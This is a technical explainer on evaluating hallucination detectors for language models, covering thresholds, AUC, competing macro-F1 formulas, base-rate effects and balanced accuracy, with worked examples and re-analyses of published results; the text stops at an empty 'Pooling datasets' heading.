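# Evaluating hallucination detectors across models and datasets: thresholds, macro-F1, AUC and transfer

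## What a hallucination detector outputs and how it is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a numerical score. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores at or above it. Researchers test a detector by running it on answers whose correctness they already know and comparing its scores or flags with the truth.

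### From an answer to a label

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical test item. When asked "What is the function of the stard10 protein?", LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered that the protein negatively regulates the mTOR pathway, a signalling route in cells. In the dataset's reference answer, STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, so the model's answer counts as wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to make such comparisons. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had it reply yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same. They also checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

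In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that covers 17 datasets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as correct, hallucinations or abstentions. For example, "It was written by Shakespeare" is a correct answer to the question of who wrote Hamlet. An answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the references or adds unsupported content. If the model replies that it lacks the data to give the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f, that is an abstention. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions from the scoring, which leaves two classes. Hallucination is the positive class, meaning the one the detector has to find.

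In most of these studies, a hallucination is an answer that a judge has marked wrong against a reference. An older and still common definition, which Farquhar and colleagues quote, is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An output can be unfaithful but correct, as when a summary adds a true fact missing from the article, or faithful but wrong, as when an answer repeats an error from a supplied document. OpenHalDet contains trivia questions with reference answers as well as news summaries and answers written from retrieved passages. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

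They look only for confabulations, a narrower target than either definition. Confabulations are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. However, the labels in their tests cover every wrong answer, including mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them.

Question answering became the standard setting partly because a short reference answer makes labeling easier, though not free of error. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verify when Uncertain* that it is often ambiguous whether two long passages agree, or whether a given detail is a hallucination at all.

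The share of hallucinated answers in a dataset, called its base rate, varies widely. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) labelled 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3 and found 73% at least partly inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies by hand and found 45 (30%) wrong. HaluEval balances hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers, but *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes real-world distributions as skewed.

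### Three kinds of detector

Researchers sort detectors by how much access to the language model they need. Black-box detectors need only text. Most of them ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, assuming that facts the model has learned will recur while invented details will vary. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 extra responses for each passage and, in one version of their method, asked a language model whether each response supported the sentence under test. They scored the sentence by averaging over the 20 responses, counting a yes as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

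Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, samples ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group *c*, and rescaling so that the groups sum to 1, gives P(c). The score is the entropy over groups:

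SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. In the printed samples for the STARD10 question, the protein is variously described as organising the cell's skeleton, restraining meiotic recombination and regulating lipid metabolism. Three groups with equal weight give an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a "discrete" variant that estimates each group's probability, P(c), by counting the answers in it. This variant needs no token probabilities, so *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) treats it as a text-only method. Semantic entropy can therefore belong to either family, depending on the variant.

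White-box detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in each layer to predict the next token. The simplest is a linear probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) fits one to the activations *h* at the last token, roughly 4,000 numbers. The weights *w* and constant *b* are chosen so that the score σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for hallucinated examples and near 0 for correct ones, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and it needs labelled examples, unlike the sampling methods above.

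In practice, the choice often depends on how much access the model's provider allows. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that commercial services commonly expose token probabilities but not activations. A probe therefore usually requires a self-hosted model.

### Six scored answers

Suppose a detector has scored six answers, four of them hallucinated and two correct, so the base rate is 67%. The table lists the answers from highest score to lowest. The remaining columns show the results when the threshold is set to that row's score.

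| Answer | Score | Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | hallucinated | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | hallucinated | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.70 | correct | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.50 | hallucinated | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
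| E | 0.40 | hallucinated | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| F | 0.10 | correct | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Take a threshold of 0.70. The detector flags A, B and C. A and B are hallucinated, which makes two true positives (TP). C is correct, so flagging it is a false alarm, one false positive (FP). D and E are hallucinated but slip through as two false negatives (FN), and F is the one true negative (TN). These four confusion counts yield all the other figures in the row:

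- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 2/4 = 0.50.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 1/2 = 0.50.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: TP / (TP + FP) = 2/3 = 0.67.
- Positive-class F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: 2PR / (P + R) = 4/7 = 0.57.

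A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two numbers, so neither high precision nor high recall alone is enough for a high F1. However, a useless detector that flags every answer can also have a high F1, as the last row of the table shows: at a threshold of 0.10, F1 is 0.80, the second-highest in the table. The formula leaves out true negatives, and where hallucinations are common, flagging every answer lowers precision only a little. Macro-F1 includes true negatives by averaging this F1 with the F1 for correct answers.

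Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold. In the example, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, rises to (0, 0.50), moves right to (0.50, 0.50), rises to (0.50, 1) and ends at (1, 1). The area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. *HalluScan* (2026) defines AUROC as the integral of the true positive rate over the false positive rate.

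A simpler calculation gives the same AUC. Pairing every hallucinated answer with every correct one gives eight pairs. A and B each outscore both correct answers, and D and E each outscore only F, so the hallucinated answer has the higher score in six of the eight pairs, or 0.75. The AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, and scores unrelated to the truth have an AUC of 0.5 on average. Farquhar and colleagues define the AUC as the probability that a correct answer receives more confidence than an incorrect one, which gives the same value because confidence is the score with its direction reversed.

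The pair count doesn't depend on a threshold, or on the base rate as long as the scores within each class stay the same. Suppose the dataset held ten copies of each correct answer. At a threshold of 0.70, recall and the false positive rate would still be 0.50, and the AUC would still be 0.75. Precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.17, because there would now be ten false positives to two true ones, and F1 would drop from 0.57 to 0.25. Any measure that includes precision depends on the base rate in this way. Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random detector of inaccurate sentences scores 0.73, the base rate of their data. A reader used to AUC, where chance is 0.5, could easily mistake that for a respectable result. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.83 on the same measure.

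Studies differ in how they rank the detector families by AUC. On question answering, across four language models, Li and colleagues report 0.63 to 0.74 for a SelfCheckGPT variant based on entailment, 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.81 for a supervised probe called SAPLMA. Earlier, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy outperformed a logistic-regression probe, with an average AUC of 0.790 against 0.687 over 30 combinations of task and model. The two studies used different language models, datasets and probes, and Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. Lee and colleagues report 0.952 for their linear probe, but they tested it on correct and hallucinated answers that were supplied to the language models rather than generated by them, and they restrict their claims to that setting.

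A detector in use operates at a single threshold, which is one point on the curve that AUC summarizes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports results at chosen thresholds for a detector that monitors LLaDA, a diffusion language model, as it generates an answer. With the false positive rate held at or below 30%, the detector caught 66% of hallucinations on TriviaQA, 69% on HotpotQA and 88% on PopQA, three datasets of factual questions. Up to three in ten correct answers would then be wrongly flagged, which may be acceptable in a research tool but may be too many for a product.

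Some detectors return only yes or no. One baseline from Farquhar and colleagues asks the language model whether a statement is likely to be true. Such a detector needs no threshold and has one false positive rate and one true positive rate, so it gives a single point on the ROC plot. Computing an area requires joining that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines. In the example, a yes-or-no detector that flagged A, B and C would have its point at (0.50, 0.50) and an area of 0.50, whereas the scores that produced the same three flags have an area of 0.75. Repeated sampling can turn yes-or-no answers into a score. In another baseline, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 a similar question ten times and used the fraction of yes replies as the model's confidence.

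### Test splits and new test sets

A detector usually scores better on the data used to build it than on other data, so researchers divide a labelled dataset into three parts. They fit the detector, for instance the weights of a probe, on the training split. They use the validation split to make the remaining choices, such as which layer to probe and where to set the threshold. They don't use the test split until the end, when they measure the results they report. Li and colleagues divide each dataset 60/20/20 and keep the proportion of hallucinated answers the same in all three parts.

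The table shows why the threshold must not come from the test split. The best F1 is 0.89, at a threshold of 0.40, but choosing that threshold requires seeing the six labels, and it may do much worse on the next six answers. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), a study of detectors for video models, takes its thresholds from 100 separate samples and keeps them fixed while evaluating on 800 others.

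Even a clean test split shares much with the training split. The questions come from the same collection, the same language model wrote the answers, the same judge labelled them, and the base rate is about the same. A detector's score on this split therefore measures in-distribution performance. A new test set changes at least one of these things, for example by using biomedical questions instead of trivia, or answers from another model. Farquhar and colleagues trained their logistic-regression probe either on the dataset they tested it on or on one of the others, and it performed worse when the datasets did not match.

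*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends routinely testing detectors on a different dataset from the one used to tune them. For example, a detector tuned on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, could be evaluated on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved documents. The paper recommends this even for detectors that learn without labels, because their settings are also tuned on some dataset. By this standard, the 0.952 that Lee and colleagues report is an in-distribution figure, because it comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which each of five parts of one dataset serves in turn as the test split.

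## Macro-F1 and what it rewards

In terms of the confusion counts, the two class scores and their average, macro-F1, are:

F1(hallucinated) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(correct) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 = ½ [F1(hallucinated) + F1(correct)]

In the six-answer example, a threshold of 0.10 flags every answer and gives a positive-class F1 of 0.80. F1 for correct answers is 0 because there are no true negatives, so macro-F1 is only 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.80 lowers positive-class F1 to 0.67 but raises macro-F1 to 0.67, because F1 for correct answers also rises to 0.67.

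### Two formulas with one name

Some researchers use the name macro-F1 for a different calculation. They average precision over the two classes, average recall in the same way, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

Second formula = 2 · P̄ · R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this value is never lower than the first and derived the gap between them. With *h* for hallucinated and *c* for correct answers, the gap for two classes is

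(P_h R_c − P_c R_h)² / [(P_h + R_h)(P_c + R_c)(P_h + R_h + P_c + R_c)]

The gap between the two formulas is zero when precision equals recall in each class. It grows when a detector makes one kind of error much more often than the other, and it can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. One of their confusion matrices, recast as hallucination detection, has 10,100 hallucinated answers and 100 correct ones. The detector flags 100 of the hallucinated answers and nothing else, so it misses 99% of the hallucinations. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, because recall is only 0.01 for the hallucinated class and precision is only 0.01 for the correct class. The first formula therefore gives 0.02. Precision and recall each average 0.505 across the two classes, so the second formula gives 0.505.

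The two formulas can also rank detectors differently. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models judge whether replies in information-seeking dialogues are hallucinated. It uses the first formula, which gives Llama-2-70B-chat a score of 60.2 out of 100 and Vicuna-13B 54.8. Applying the second formula to the models' averaged precision and recall gives 62.2 and 67.6, which reverses the order. Since about 40% of the replies in the dataset are hallucinated, the reported accuracy and averaged recall imply that Vicuna-13B, which the second formula ranks higher, caught only about 19% of hallucinations and flagged about 1% of correct replies. Llama-2-70B-chat caught about 73% of hallucinations and flagged about 48% of correct replies.

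Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula for this reason, and ask researchers at least to say which one they used, but many do not. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers computed macro-F1 from averaged precision and recall.

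### One detector at three base rates

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers at three base rates of hallucination.

| Base rate | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 (hallucinated) | F1 (correct) | Macro-F1 | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
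| 80% | 640 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 10 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, yet macro-F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.58 because precision on correct answers, the share of unflagged answers that are correct, falls. That share drops from 400 of 500 at a base rate of 50% to 40 of 230 at 95%, where the other 190 unflagged answers are missed hallucinations. Positive-class F1 rises over the same three rows. If hallucinations are the rare class instead, at base rates of 20% and 5%, macro-F1 is again 0.74 and 0.58, but positive-class F1 drops to 0.62 and 0.29.

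Base rates can differ this much within a single benchmark. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that in RAGTruth, 95% of LLaMA-2 13B's answers on the data-to-text task (describing a business from structured data) contain hallucinations, compared with 31% of its news summaries. The detector in the table would have a macro-F1 of 0.58 on the first task and 0.78 on the second. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that the detector handles summaries better.

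Opitz describes a correction he calls prevalence calibration, which rescales the confusion counts so that both classes have the same total before the metric is computed. All three rows then have a macro-F1 of 0.80. However, the corrected score describes a hypothetical balanced dataset, not the one the researchers tested on.

### What an uninformative detector scores

Suppose a detector's scores have nothing to do with the truth, and its threshold flags a share *q* of the answers in a large sample with base rate *b*. Then TP = qb as a share of all answers. The denominator 2TP + FP + FN is the number of flagged answers plus the number of hallucinated ones, or q + b. Treating correct answers in the same way gives

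F1(hallucinated) = 2qb / (q + b)

F1(correct) = 2(1 − q)(1 − b) / (2 − q − b)

The first expression rises with *q*, so an uninformative detector maximizes its positive-class F1 by flagging everything, which gives 2b / (1 + b). At a base rate of 80%, that is 0.89. The detector in the table, which catches 80% of hallucinations with a false positive rate of 20%, scores only 0.86 at the same base rate.

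Macro-F1 ranks these two correctly, at 0.44 for flagging everything and 0.74 for the real detector. It also has a ceiling of ½ for uninformative scores. For such scores, macro-F1 is the sum of qb / (q + b) and (1 − q)(1 − b) / (2 − q − b). The product of two numbers is never more than the square of their average, so the first term is at most (q + b) / 4 and the second is at most (2 − q − b) / 4. These limits add up to ½. Macro-F1 reaches ½ only when q = b, meaning the detector flags a share of answers equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 80%, flagging a random 80% of answers gives 0.50, flagging by coin toss gives 0.45 and flagging nothing gives 0.17. In a small test set, an uninformative detector can score above 0.5 by chance.

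In HalluDial, Llama-2-7B-chat labeled nearly every reply as hallucinated and had a positive-class F1 of 57.1, higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's 54.3. But its macro-F1 was 28.6, compared with 67.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

A macro-F1 below 0.5 does not prove that a detector's scores are uninformative. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested six off-the-shelf detectors on answers to questions about scientific papers in nine languages. All six had an overall macro-F1 below 0.46, and the paper describes most configurations as near or below random. But Sinha and colleagues split each paper into passages and used the highest hallucination probability from any passage, which they expected to bias the detectors toward flagging. A detector that flags everything has a macro-F1 of 0.09 when 10% of answers are hallucinated, and one of the six scored 0.093 on Telugu.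 Excessive flagging could produce such a score even if the probabilities ranked the answers fairly well.

When one class is very rare, a detector can have a lower macro-F1 than random flagging. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the tokens at which a hallucination begins, and in one of its test sets these are 57 of 11,914 tokens, or 0.48%. A detector with the same 80% and 20% rates would have a macro-F1 of about 0.46 there, while flagging a random 0.48% of the tokens would be expected to score about 0.50.

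### Columns labelled F1

Since the trivial levels differ so much, a reader needs to know which F1 a table contains. Some papers make this clear. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) names hallucinated answers as the positive class, and *HalluScan* gives formulas for precision, recall and F1 for flagged hallucinations. In other papers the heading is just "F1", and the reader has to work out which one it is from the numbers.

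The RAGTruth results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* need such a check. The first three numerical columns below come from the paper's data-to-text results for LLaMA-2 7B. The last two are not in the paper and were calculated from its reported precision and recall. SAPLMA is the supervised probe described earlier, and ReDeEP is a detector that compares a model's use of a supplied document with its use of stored knowledge.

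| Detector | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Positive-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.8200 | 1.0000 | 0.4505 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| ReDeEP | 0.7931 | 0.7480 | 0.7699 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

SAPLMA's score of 0.4505 is a macro-F1, while ReDeEP's 0.7699 is a positive-class F1. SAPLMA flagged every answer, and 82% of the answers were hallucinated, so its precision was 0.82 and its recall 1.00. Its score cannot be the harmonic mean of the two, because it is lower than both. ReDeEP's score is the harmonic mean of its reported precision and recall. If 82% of its answers were also hallucinated, that precision and recall imply an F1 of only 0.10 for correct answers and a macro-F1 of 0.43.

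The printed column gives ReDeEP 0.77 and SAPLMA 0.45, but the two scores use different measures. When both detectors are scored on the same measure, SAPLMA scores higher on either one, even though it simply flagged everything. Neither detector was useful on this task at the thresholds used for these figures.

The two macro-F1 formulas give the same value when a detector flags everything, so the SAPLMA row where this happens cannot show which formula the paper used. Another SAPLMA row, for question answering, has a precision of 0.4058 and a recall of 0.5385 at a base rate of 34.67%. From these figures, the first formula gives 0.5498 and the second gives 0.557. The paper reports 0.5498, which matches the first formula.

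The paper's logistic-regression rows seem to follow another convention. For LLaMA-3 8B on question answering, precision is 0.8928, recall 0.8750 and F1 0.8685. Since F1 is lower than both, the precision and recall are probably averages over the two classes as well. The AUC in that row is also 0.8750, as it would be if computed from yes-or-no flags instead of scores. Flags give a single point on the ROC plot, and the area under the curve through that point equals the average recall of the two classes.

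### What each measure assumes about costs

That average recall is also called balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ (TPR + 1 − FPR)

Balanced accuracy depends only on the two error rates, so it is 0.80 in every row of the base-rate table. An uninformative detector scores 0.50 on average, whatever share of answers it flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should use it instead of F1 or macro-F1 to choose the automated judges that label language-model responses. In one of their cases, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68) and on positive-class F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

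Judge A, which Collot and colleagues call the correct choice, has 16 fewer misses than B but 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Every measure has a built-in ratio for weighing misses against false alarms. The table shows how many additional false alarms lower each measure as much as one additional miss, first near Judge A and then near the 80%/20% detector at a base rate of 80%. For the two F1 measures, these ratios hold only for small changes.

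| Measure | Judge A, base rate 8.3% | 80%/20% detector, base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Positive-class F1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Macro-F1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 11 | 0.25 |

For balanced accuracy, the rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of hallucinated ones, or 917/83 in the first case. Opitz compares this to a bookmaker's fair odds, under which a correct call pays more when the class is rarer. For positive-class F1, the rate is (TP + FN + FP) / TP, which is never below 1, so a miss always counts at least as much as a false alarm. For macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, the rate can fall below 1, as it does at a base rate of 80%.

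Giving the two classes equal weight therefore makes errors on the rarer class more expensive, whatever harm they do. This can be badly wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to screen answers about drug doses, and its test set is 80% hallucinated. Balanced accuracy would count one needless warning as heavily as four missed errors, and macro-F1 would also count the warning more heavily than a miss. Positive-class F1 leans the right way here, but only slightly, and flagging everything already scores 0.89. The hospital would do better to put a price on each error and compare detectors by expected cost per answer:

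b · (1 − TPR) · (cost of a miss) + (1 − b) · FPR · (cost of a false alarm)

Here *b* should be the base rate the hospital expects in use. Collot and colleagues note that a safety team may care most about recall, and they advise looking at the confusion counts alongside any single number.

Collot and colleagues' argument for balanced accuracy is stronger for comparing language models than for screening individual answers. If a model's true hallucination rate is *x*, the detector measures TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x), so the true difference between two models is multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, true hallucination rates of 30% and 40% appear as 38% and 44%. Balanced accuracy rises with TPR − FPR, whereas macro-F1 also depends on the test set's base rate. In their 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy selected the one that best ranked the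 models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 61.7% for positive-class F1. The simulation assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model, which they acknowledge may not hold.

Macro-F1 has an advantage over balanced accuracy when people have to act on the flags. On the hallucination-onset tokens, the 80%/20% detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 even though about 98% of its flags are false alarms. Its macro-F1 is 0.46, which is low enough to indicate a problem. Opitz points out that macro-F1 is high only when a system does well on both classes and predicts each about as often as it occurs. That is a reasonable requirement if the test set has the same base rate as the data the detector will be used on. When the future base rate is uncertain, he suggests reporting the recall for each class, so that readers can calculate the expected precision at any base rate,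 provided the error rates hold.

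## Why AUC and macro-F1 can rank detectors differently

The recall for each class fixes a single point on a detector's ROC curve. Macro-F1 follows from that point and the base rate. With T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

F1(hallucinated) = 2bT / [bT + (1 − b)F + b]

F1(correct) = 2(1 − b)(1 − F) / [(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − T) + (1 − b)]

AUC averages T over every value of F, so it depends only on the order of the scores and needs neither a threshold nor *b*. Halving every score of a probe would not change its AUC, but a threshold fixed at 0.5 would then flag almost nothing.

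### Ten answers, two detectors

Suppose two detectors score the same ten answers, five hallucinated (H) and five correct (C). The table ranks the answers by each detector's score, highest first.

| Detector | Order | AUC | Best threshold flags | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | HHHHCCCCCH | 0.80 | top 4 | 0.90 |
| B | HHHCHCHCCC | 0.88 | top 5 | 0.80 |

Five hallucinated and five correct answers form 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Detector A misplaces only one hallucinated answer, but puts it below all five correct ones, so it ranks five pairs wrongly and has an AUC of 20/25. Detector B puts its fourth hallucinated answer below one correct answer and its fifth below two, so it ranks three pairs wrongly and has an AUC of 22/25.

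Macro-F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each answer falls, not on how far out of place it is. With the top four answers flagged, A has one miss and no false alarms, which gives F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.91 for the two classes. B has no threshold with so few errors. Flagging its top five answers gives one miss and one false alarm, and both F1 scores are 0.80.

The ROC curves of the two detectors cross. A reaches a true positive rate of 0.80 with no false alarms and stays at that rate until it has flagged every correct answer. B reaches only 0.60 before its first false alarm, but it matches A at a false positive rate of 0.20 and catches every hallucination at 0.40. A's true positive rate is 0.20 higher over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, and B's is 0.20 higher over the last three fifths. B therefore has the larger area under the curve, although A has the best single point.

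### Crossing curves, base rates and misplaced thresholds

The two measures can disagree in this way only if the detectors' ROC curves cross, though crossing does not guarantee a disagreement. Suppose one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the same test set. Its AUC is then at least as high. For any threshold on the other detector, it also has a threshold with the same false positive rate that catches at least as many hallucinations. Catching more hallucinations at the same false positive rate raises the F1 scores of both classes, so its best macro-F1 is at least as high too.

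When two detectors' curves cross, the base rate affects which part of the curves matters for macro-F1. The next table keeps both detectors' rankings the same but adds eight copies of each correct answer (base rate 10%) or of each hallucinated answer (90%). In every row, each detector uses its best threshold.

| Base rate | A: AUC | B: AUC | A: best macro-F1 | B: best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
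| 10% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

At a base rate of 90%, A misses nine hallucinations instead of one, and the set has only five correct answers. B can catch every hallucination with two false alarms, and it now scores higher on both AUC and macro-F1. A's best macro-F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.71 as the base rate rises down the table, so the base rate also affects comparisons between datasets.

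A misplaced threshold can make AUC and macro-F1 disagree even when the ROC curves do not cross. A detector with the perfect order HHHHHCCCCC has an AUC of 1. If its threshold is above all ten scores, it flags nothing and its macro-F1 is 0.33, well below that of A or B. This can happen when scores shift on new data and the threshold is not updated.

Giving every detector its best threshold removes this last kind of disagreement. Crossing curves and the base rate still have an effect, but the base rate can reverse the order of two detectors on one test set only if their curves cross. Macro-F1 at a threshold chosen on the test labels is useful for diagnosis but is not a forecast of performance in use.

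### Two published disagreements

Some published gaps between F1 and AUC have a simpler explanation than crossing curves. In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) had language models answer each question ten times, measured how far the answers supported or contradicted the question and one another, and trained classifiers on these measurements. For Mistral-7B's answers to MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, one classifier has an F1 of 0.91 but an AUC of 0.48, which means its scores rank the answers no better than chance.

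The F1 in this table fits weighted F1, which multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the data and adds the results. It is probably not positive-class F1 or macro-F1. On the general-knowledge questions in the human-labelled test set, several classifiers have an AUC of about 0.50 and an F1 of either 0.16 or 0.55. At a base rate of 32%, flagging everything gives a weighted F1 of 0.16 and flagging nothing gives 0.55. Positive-class F1 would be 0.48 and 0, and macro-F1 would be 0.24 and 0.40.

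About 94% of the MathQA answers appear to be hallucinated. Flagging every answer would give a weighted F1 of 0.91, matching the reported figure, but a macro-F1 of only 0.48. The classifier with the AUC of 0.48 may have done little more than that.

The same table has five other classifiers for these answers, each using different input features. They also all have an F1 of 0.91, but their AUCs range from 0.45 to 0.86. The one with an AUC of 0.86 has an accuracy of 0.90, lower than the 94% it would get by flagging every answer, so it must have left some unflagged. Its accuracy and weighted F1 imply a macro-F1 of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Macro-F1 would therefore have ranked this classifier best of the six, as AUC does, whereas weighted F1 is the same for all six. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to plain accuracy, and proved that weighted F1 can even rise when a classifier makes more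 errors.

The results on HaluEval in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* are harder to explain. The detector is DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify text. One variant uses Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs the network 20 times on each answer with a random part of its units switched off, and averages the 20 probabilities. Other variants either average that mean with the ordinary single-pass probability or feed both to a logistic regression, the "meta-classifier", along with the spread of the 20 probabilities and a measure of similarity between the context and the response.

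| Variant | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| MC dropout | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.978 |
| Simple average | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.979 |
| Meta-classifier | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.960 |

MC dropout has the highest F1 and the simple average has the highest AUC, though a lead of 0.001 in AUC means little. Moving from a single pass to MC dropout raises F1 by 0.016 but AUC by only 0.001. According to the paper, the detector already ordered the answers almost as well as it could, and averaging mainly corrected the classification of answers close to the threshold.

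The threshold may also have been poorly chosen. The test set has 4,500 answers, about half of them hallucinated. The reported accuracy and F1 imply about 250 false alarms and 140 misses for the single pass, and about 120 false alarms and 185 misses for MC dropout. These counts are approximate because of rounding, but false alarms clearly fell sharply and misses probably rose. Raising the threshold on the single-pass scores would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses. The paper does not report the single pass at its best threshold, so we can't tell whether MC dropout produced better scores or just had a better threshold. At least one of the paper's figures is also wrong, because it reports an accuracy of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.96 on balanced summarization data, where F1 can't exceed 0.943 at that accuracy.

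The meta-classifier nearly matches MC dropout on accuracy and F1 but has a clearly lower AUC. Since the two detectors perform almost equally well at their chosen thresholds, the meta-classifier's ROC curve must be lower elsewhere. It might therefore do worse than MC dropout at a much stricter or looser threshold. The paper attributes the lower AUC to the similarity measure, which has an AUC of about 0.38 on its own and which the paper describes as nearly random. This explanation is not fully convincing, because reversing the score raises its AUC to 0.62, and a logistic regression can do that by giving the score a negative weight.

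The same paper tests four detectors on 106 claims from SciFact, a biomedical dataset, where the rankings differ more. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 figures.

| Training | AUC | Positive-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval only | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.26 |
| SciFact only | 0.582 | 0.488 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.46 |
| PubMedBERT (pre-trained on biomedical text), then SciFact | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.73 |

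The detector trained only on HaluEval has a higher positive-class F1 than the one trained only on SciFact, but its scores match those of flagging every claim. AUC and macro-F1 both rank the SciFact detector higher. Of the two detectors in the middle rows, the one trained on both datasets has the higher AUC but the lower macro-F1. It flags 83 claims when only 37 are hallucinated, which suggests that its threshold is too low. Its lead in AUC is also uncertain, because an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 37 hallucinated and 69 correct claims.

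### Pooling datasets

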